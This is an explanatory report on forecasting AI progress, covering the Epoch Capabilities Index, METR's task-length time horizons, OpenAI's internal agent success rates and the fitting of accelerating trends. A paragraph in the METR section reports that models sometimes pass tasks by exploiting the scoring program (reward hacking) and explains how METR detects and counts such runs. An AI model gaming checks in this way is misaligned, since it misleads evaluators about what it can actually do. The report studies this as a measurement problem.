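If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and the detector catches every real doubling, a false-alarm rate of 38% means that an alarm should raise that probability to only about 23%. The simulated scores also followed the S-curve that the fitting method assumes, so the detector could be less reliable on real benchmarks that behave differently. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

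### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' original units, the June 2024 version of Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. One original unit therefore equals roughly 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

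Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the same formula that produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch AI reports the average of these values with a 90% interval. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. To qualify, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative about capability.

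Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can be useful for very different lengths of time. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model must gain about 35 capability points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI. If frontier models gain 13 points a year, they would cross that range in nearly three years on WeirdML and about one year on ARC-AGI.

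Epoch AI's capability index puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. If GPT-5 scored 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, Astra's expected score would be about 97%. The index values mean little on their own, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI refits everything together when new results arrive, so an old model's value can shift slightly. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

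### One ability or several

A single index makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. The raw scores support this. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

Some of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations for benchmarks that cover long periods with few results. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability are correlated among children because both increase as they grow up. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence than their size suggests that today's best models share one general ability.

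Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for a second dimension. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. The first component explained about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as one would expect of a general ability. The second explained only slightly more variation than it would in random data.

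Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks that require a model to act by itself, and its models had not become equally strong at everything else.

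The article offers two explanations for the large first component. There may be one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance everywhere. Or there may be many separate abilities that customers want, and developers pay to improve them all at once. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not simply to having many of them. But both explanations predict correlation, so it can't show which is right. Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, although that training could also improve performance on other tasks.

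The difference matters for a long forecast. If one ability underlies performance on every task, a rising index is a reasonable guide even to jobs that no benchmark covers. If developers improve each skill separately, the index can keep rising while AI lags at a job they haven't trained it for, and the index will rise more slowly if they stop paying to improve such a wide range of skills.

A single scale works less well when it has to cover people as well as AI models. Most people do very well on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both. An August 2026 Bayesian version of the index therefore gives each test-taker, human or AI, four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks independently, and answering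 the kinds of questions found in older benchmarks. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did.

On the scientific axis, the best models scored above every human group, including committees of experts. On long independent tasks, they were about level with skilled people who had no specialist training, and on trend, they would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they were on course to reach individual experts in spring 2027 and the top human performers in mid-2028. The forecast date for a threshold therefore depends on which ability it mainly requires, and a single index doesn't show those differences.

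The four axes are less certain than the better predictions suggest. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every ability, and that newer models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted some crossing dates by years.

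Epoch AI takes a simpler approach to specialised thresholds, publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the relevant benchmarks alone. A model with a general score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, meaning that it does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index contained almost none, even though governments and AI companies are particularly interested in the field.

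### Straight lines and exponentials

Even if one dimension is enough, the size of a step along it depends partly on choices made by the people who built the scale. Take a different measure of capability, H, which doubles with every 5 points of C:

H = 2^((C − 130)/5)

Suppose the best model has a C of 130 in 2024, 140 in 2025 and 150 in 2026. Its H is then 1, 4 and 16. C grows linearly while H grows exponentially, even though both rank the models in the same order.

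Benchmark scores can't show which measure is correct. If h is the benchmark's difficulty in the new units, the score formula becomes

score = 1/(1 + (h/H)^k), where k = 5α/ln 2

With a slope of 0.2, a model whose H is four times h has an expected score of 88%, the same as when it stood 10 points above D. Every other prediction is also unchanged, so the same scores can be described as either steady or exponential growth in capability.

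The choice of units does affect forecasts that extend a straight line. In the example, a straight line in C reaches 160 in 2027. That level corresponds to an H of 64, which a straight line through the 2025 and 2026 values of H reaches only in 2030. Few forecasters would draw the second line, because H has clearly been curving upwards. Past data can rule out units in which the record is obviously curved, but with a few years of noisy results, the record may look straight enough in several units.

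Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This property comes from the S-curve in the formula. With a slope of 0.2, an improvement in a score from 50% to 73% counts for 5 points, and so does one from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. Under that line, the second improvement counts for only about two-thirds as much as the first.

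The formula also assumes that all benchmarks have S-curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can still broadly rank models, but they can't show how much better one model is than another. A claim that progress is now 1.9 times as fast, such as METR's claim about Anthropic, requires a one-point gain to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

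Changes in the tests can have a similar effect. Researchers write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and many of those published since 2024 focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which newer models are specifically trained to do. If the index gives these skills more weight than it used to, it may rise faster even when broader ability is not improving any faster. This is one reason to be careful with apparent breaks in the ECI trend.

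### Giving the scale a meaning outside the tests

A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by tying the index to a quantity that has its own units, such as training compute. Within a family of models trained with the same methods, C rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues used this relationship to estimate algorithmic progress. In the three families of Meta's Llama models they examined, ten times the compute added an average of 0.39 units to C, or about 9 ECI points. A forecaster can then describe a gain of that size as what a developer would get from ten times the compute with the same methods, and this description still holds if someone rescales C. The conversion is uncertain, though, because each family has only four models. Ten times the compute added 0.28 units for Llama 3.1 and 0.46 for Llama 2.

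Task length is easier for most people to interpret than C. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the time horizon doubled with each additional 0.19 units of C. Epoch AI gave a similar figure, about 5 ECI points per doubling, when it launched the index. If C grew by 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Small errors in C become large errors in hours, since the ten best models in the original data were within about 0.2 units of one another, and that gap corresponds to a twofold difference in horizon.

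Hours may not be the true scale of ability either. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, a steadily improving model's time horizon will rise exponentially. But hours still matter to a company deciding whether to hand over a week's work, and the company can check the forecast by giving a model that work.

Human experts provide a third anchor. A forecaster can tell whether a model has passed them by checking which performs better, but predicting when that will happen still requires a trend in some chosen units. The comparison also depends on what the test measures. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge in the four-axis dataset, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Such a test mainly rewards broad factual knowledge, so a model could outscore experts on it years before it could do their research.

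## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR measures time horizons by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and running models on the same tasks. The best models can now do most of the tasks that METR has timed, so their horizons have become hard to measure. Forecasters also disagree about how much real work a given horizon represents.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 longer tasks from the HCAST collection, and seven AI research tasks of at least eight hours. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the example of writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes programmers about eight hours.

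METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. People had an eight-hour limit, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. The average excludes anyone who gave up or ran out of time, which probably makes the recorded times for the hardest tasks too short.

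The model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and tackle a task step by step. METR adjusts this setup on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each test task, about a thousand runs in all. Human time turns out to be a good guide to difficulty for models too. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR can therefore fit a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

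chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. It is 80% when (t/h)^k equals a quarter, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 4^(1/k)

METR's first results for GPT-5, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% success. The first is about 5.5 times the second, so k is roughly 0.8, and the same curve then gives the chance of success at any other task length.

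| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A steeper curve brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. With twice the slope and the same 50% horizon, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been about an hour. If the slope stays the same from one model to the next, both horizons grow at the same rate and the 80% horizon stays a fixed number of doublings behind. With GPT-5's slope, the lag is about two and a half doublings, or ten months at four months per doubling. METR does find very similar trends for the two horizons.

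A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would have helped only with the last group.

### Horizons so far

Lee's figures and METR's later results give a series that spans seven years.

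| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work-week |

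GPT-5's time horizon is three hours here instead of 2 hours 17 minutes because METR switched in January 2026 to Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks and new testing software. The switch raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by about 0.4 of a doubling. METR did not retest models from before 2023, so its longest trend combines results from two task suites.

The value for GPT-6 Astra comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news outlet The Information. It fits the earlier results, since a rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months.

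### Too few long tasks

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The interval is wide because the fit needs failures as well as successes. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, the data contain little evidence of how much longer a task would have to be for the model to fail. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

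Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. To replace the guesses, METR would have to pay people to do the tasks. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. Three successful attempts, about the average in the original suite, would cost at least $24,000, and METR would have to find experienced people who could spend a month on each attempt.

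The estimated horizon also depends on how METR fits the curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that the correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Too strong a penalty on the slope would cause this kind of overestimate, because it flattens the curve, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The change was about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress, which is small compared with the uncertainty from having so few long tasks.

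Cheating is a larger problem. Models sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people review before settling the score. Suppose a model does 16-hour tasks honestly in 50% of runs and cheats in another 10%. If cheating counts as failure, the 50% horizon is 16 hours. If it counts as success, the pass rate is 60%, and with GPT-5's slope the horizon rises to about 26 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gives about 21 hours. A model that cheats more than its predecessors can therefore land above or below the trend depending on how those runs are counted.

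*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of evaluations that METR published on 20 November 2026. The suite now includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Longer tasks allow the suite to measure longer horizons, but any error in their estimated human times carries over directly to the measured horizon. If people would really need 20 hours for the tasks that METR lists at 40, a model with a measured horizon of 40 hours would really have one of 20.

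### Converting index points into hours

Forecasters can also estimate a horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index when METR hasn't measured it. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, applies the rate of about five ECI points per doubling to the 80% horizon. As a formula,

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in ECI ÷ 5)

GPT-6 Astra scores 17 ECI points higher than GPT-5, which is 3.4 doublings at five points per doubling. Since GPT-5's 50% horizon is three hours, this implies a horizon of 32 hours for Astra, not far from the reported work-week. But the estimate is sensitive to the conversion rate, and would be 57 hours at four points per doubling or 21 hours at six.

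The rule also converts the index's growth rate into a doubling time for the horizon. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's data, the frontier has gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the index since August 2025. Epoch AI itself estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's.

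The conversion rate comes from models whose general scores and coding ability rose together. A model that gained its points mainly in mathematics would get a longer estimated horizon even if it had not improved at long tasks. The rule is also least certain for the newest models, because it extends a relationship that METR measured mostly on tasks of a few hours or less.

### How far the tasks resemble real work

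Even a precise horizon measures performance only on METR's tasks, and Witkin argues that these are too artificial to show much about AI's effect on real jobs. A program marks them, they involve no other people or agents, and a single mistake is rarely fatal. METR scored its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of "messiness" that make real work harder. None of the models in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

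METR accepts much of this, including that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. If messy work follows the same pattern, a forecaster can keep the growth rate but needs to set a longer benchmark horizon as the threshold for a given amount of real work.

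The November evaluations give some reason to doubt that it holds for judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can check the answer.

Witkin's second objection is to the human completion times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each task had only about three successful attempts. It also paid people by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. The objection to hourly pay is weaker because METR also paid bonuses for speed. On a task that takes four hours on average, the fastest person received a bonus worth another four hours' pay, which is more than most people would gain by stalling.

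Small, unrepresentative samples still make the human times unreliable, but the effect on a forecast depends on whether the error changes with task length. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the forecast's starting point is one doubling too high, but the growth rate is unaffected. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error were larger or smaller for longer tasks. The time limit on human attempts could cause such an error, because it excludes the slowest attempts at the longest tasks.

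Some models may also have seen the answers in training. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, and Witkin found public solutions or questions for 21 of the 35 task families he could identify in METR's suite. Memorised answers would raise the measured horizons. They would also exaggerate the growth if newer models had memorised more than older ones, which is plausible because newer models train on more recent text.

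In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects mainly to the 50% success rate. He wrote in May 2026, after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview led some commentators to say that the model had broken the chart. Marcus points out that Mythos had exceeded the range of the tasks only at 50% success, with plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. He argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it.

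METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at lower success rates. Both sides can be right, because the trends could match even though the 99% horizon is much shorter. On GPT-5's fitted curve, it is about 280 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the slope stayed the same, a company that needed 99% reliability would wait eight more doublings, or nearly three years at the four-month pace, for the same length of task. Nobody has measured whether the curve keeps its shape up to 99%.

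### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI began publishing success rates for its agents on researchers' own tasks in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the rates generally rose between January and July, but that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded on their own.

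| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. iXBT also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports broader categories, with 69% for communication and 43% for research infrastructure. Watching a training run may take hours without being difficult, so time is a poorer measure of difficulty here than in METR's suite.

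Naam estimated from OpenAI's data that the company's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long. For Google, he estimated about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. The 80% horizons he inferred from the capability index are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times). He bases his claim that this gap is widening on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October.

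The two rows of OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. A logistic curve through them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours standing for the two bands, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled every five months, only a little slower than the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon barely changed, because success on the longer tasks rose proportionally more and the curve became flatter. Naam's widening gap therefore depends heavily on the success rate he chose. The gap is also smaller at 50%, where GPT-6 Astra's reported work-week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours, compared with Naam's 33 times at 80%.

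The 80% values are also sensitive to small changes in the success rates, since they lie far from either band. If October's success on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have risen only from 2.2 to 2.4 hours. Naam worked from OpenAI's fuller charts, but an 80% estimate is still less certain than a 50% estimate when agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks.

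### What could explain the gap

Some failures don't reflect the agents' ability, because a task may be ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but the figure itself depends on the size of the adjustment. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, agents that succeeded on 72% of all tasks would be succeeding on 80% of the possible ones. On the rough October curve, agents reach 72% at 32 minutes, twice the length at which they reach 80%. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the adjustment could account for part of the difference between the two companies.

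The human times also differ, because METR's testers have never seen the project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would list at ten hours might then count as a one-hour task at OpenAI. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google, or about two doublings each. At the four-month pace, the unexplained part of the gap would equal seven or eight months of progress instead of 20 or more. But ten is the top of the range, and a constant difference in speed can't explain why the gap keeps growing.

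Changes in which tasks researchers give to agents could explain some of the growth. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved, iXBT reports. Once agents can do easy four-hour tasks, researchers may start giving them hard ones, and the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. But researchers also avoid giving agents tasks that the agents would obviously fail, so the success rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of research. A laboratory could measure the change in ability more reliably by testing each new model on the same set of old research tasks.

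Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans can matter more to a forecast than the growth rate. Suppose the threshold is a task that takes OpenAI's staff 40 hours and that agents complete unaided half the time. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubling every five months, the agents' time horizon would reach 40 hours in about 21 months, in mid-2028. If the task would instead take one of METR's newcomers 40 hours, and OpenAI's staff are ten times as fast, it would take the staff only four hours, and agents would reach the threshold in early 2027.

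## Fitting the trend: straight line, break or accelerating curve

Most of the dates calculated so far assume that future doublings of the time horizon will take as long as recent ones. Other trends also fit the data, and trends that nearly match over the past can give very different dates.

### What each shape implies

The simplest candidate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale of task length, or on a latent scale such as the ECI, with every doubling taking the same time. A line with a break has a steady pace that changes at some date, so only the data after the break are useful for forecasting. On an accelerating curve, the doublings keep getting shorter. A hyperbola is an extreme case that reaches infinity on a finite date. An S-curve eventually levels off below a ceiling, so it never reaches a threshold above that ceiling.

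The work-year example starts at 16 hours and needs seven doublings. If each doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before, then

time for n doublings = d × (1 − (1 − s)^n) ÷ s

where d is the length of the first doubling. With d = 4 months and s = 0.1, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Seven of them take 40 × (1 − 0.478), or about 21 months. As n grows, (1 − s)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds d ÷ s. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, s is −0.1 and seven doublings take about 38 months. That path has no ceiling, only longer and longer waits.

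If growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling ten doublings above 16 hours, or about eight work-years, and its pace is proportional to the number of doublings left, reaching one work-year takes 48 months. If the ceiling is only six doublings above 16 hours, growth never reaches a work-year.

| Path, starting at 4 months per doubling | Horizon after one year | Wait for one work-year | Wait for three work-years |
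|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 167 hours | 21 months | 24 months |
| Break: pace doubles after one year | 128 hours | 20 months | 23 months |
| Straight line | 128 hours | 28 months | 34 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 108 hours | 38 months | 50 months |
| Ceiling ten doublings up | 96 hours | 48 months | 77 months |

Tripling the threshold length moves the forecast date only three months later if progress is accelerating, but a year or more later if it is slowing. The accelerating curve and the upward break give almost the same dates at these thresholds.

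An infinite horizon would only mean that models succeed half the time on tasks of any length. Its date is very sensitive to the curvature. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, models would reach the work-year horizon after 24 months instead of 21, but the infinite horizon after 80 months instead of 40.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests which shape predicts best. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the machine-learning problems in WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

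| Curve | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a jump allowed between them |
| One line with at most one break | Constant except at the break |
| Line with a logarithmic bend | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
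| Exponential | Rises by a growing amount each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A curve with more parameters can usually fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on models from the next six months. It then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process until no later models remained. It also left out individual data points to check whether a different curve would then predict best.

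Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single straight line from 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The conclusions held whether it used only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

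WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test. This might explain the difference, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

The agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The ECI shares some mathematics benchmarks with the mathematics index, and all three measures rely heavily on mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer. Splitting the models into two kinds also relied on hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 could have fitted a line to reasoning models. The comparison could not have found an S-curve, because none of the eight curves had a ceiling.

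### Dating the 2024 break

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the 17 models that had set a new record on the ECI. The best fit placed the join at 8 April 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, an increase of about 85%. Refitting to resampled data gave a range of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines scored better than one in about 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. The same method found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

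Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below their detector's twofold threshold for reporting an acceleration. They note that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

The estimated break in April came five months before the first reasoning models, which seems to rule them out as the cause. But the method may have put the break too early, because it requires the two lines to meet. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data to September 2026, fits separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models, which rise by 6 and 14 points a year respectively. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher when OpenAI released o1-preview. Because the gap grows by about 8 points a year, the lines cross about seven months before that release, in February 2024. If progress both jumped and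 sped up in September, a fit that allowed no jump would therefore put the break months too early.

The same data give another reason to doubt that reasoning models caused all of the acceleration. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 points a year therefore averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way, but progress in models without long reasoning may well have sped up too. Epoch AI also warns in its April report that developers increased reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each answer in the same few months, so timing alone can't identify the cause.

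A straight line has described the ECI well since the break. The reasoning line, fitted to 13 record-setting models up to June 2026, predicts a score of 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. In an early check of the line, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September. The line predicted about 165 for that month, and the score was well inside the interval.

A possible second break, in late 2025, is harder to establish. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

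### Why the published doubling times differ

METR's estimates of the time horizon's doubling time range from less than three months to about seven, mostly because they use different start dates and sets of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Seven doublings at the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 45 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 30 months |
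| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 20 months |

Starting the fit later gives a faster pace because it leaves out the slow early years, but it also gives more weight to any one-off jump. At five ECI points per doubling, the 4.7-point jump between Epoch AI's two lines would equal nearly one doubling of the time horizon. The fit from 2024 covers roughly six doublings. If one of those was a jump that won't recur, the lasting doubling time is closer to 105 days than to 89.

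The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of old models and raising those of recent ones. METR's horizon for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Over the 986 days between the two models' releases, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones, which gives doubling times of 172 and 151 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

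METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. If those estimates are too long, steady progress will look like acceleration.

The figure of about four months is close to METR's 131 days. Ho and colleagues note that the original time-horizon research had already suggested a possible change from seven months to four in 2024.

The choice of success level matters when the gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons widens. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on it or slightly below at 80%. He puts its horizons at 14 hours and one hour respectively, a gap of 3.8 doublings, compared with only about 2.5 for GPT-5. In early 2026, a forecaster would therefore have seen a hint of acceleration only in the 50% results.

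### Reasons for acceleration and for slowing

The main argument for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, is that longer tasks may not need many new skills. Todd writes that many people expect that once a model has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks, it will manage tasks of several months too.

A simple model of error correction shows how the time horizon could grow faster than exponentially. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes at a steady rate and fails only if it doesn't catch one. Its time horizon is then inversely proportional to the share of mistakes it misses. Catching 95% of them instead of 90% doubles the horizon, and going from 95% to 97.5% doubles it again. If the share it catches rises by one percentage point a month, the first doubling takes five months, the second takes two and a half, and the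 horizon becomes infinite after ten months. But if halving the missed share always takes the same amount of time, the horizon grows exponentially. If the last few mistakes are especially hard to catch, growth slows.

A reader of Todd's essay replied that a junior programmer who can complete tasks that take several weeks can't necessarily guide a million-line project as well as a senior programmer. This is a good objection because work on that scale may need skills that shorter tasks don't require, such as choosing a design that will still suit the project two years later. It doesn't rule out acceleration, since AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up its own development.

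Progress may slow because developers can't keep expanding reinforcement learning as cheaply as they did from its small base, and because growth in total compute may slow as well. Todd considers whether a jump in model size explains why Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was much larger. Such a jump brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later. In the work-year example, if the fast pace lasts one more year and then returns to seven months per doubling, the threshold arrives after 40 months instead of 28.

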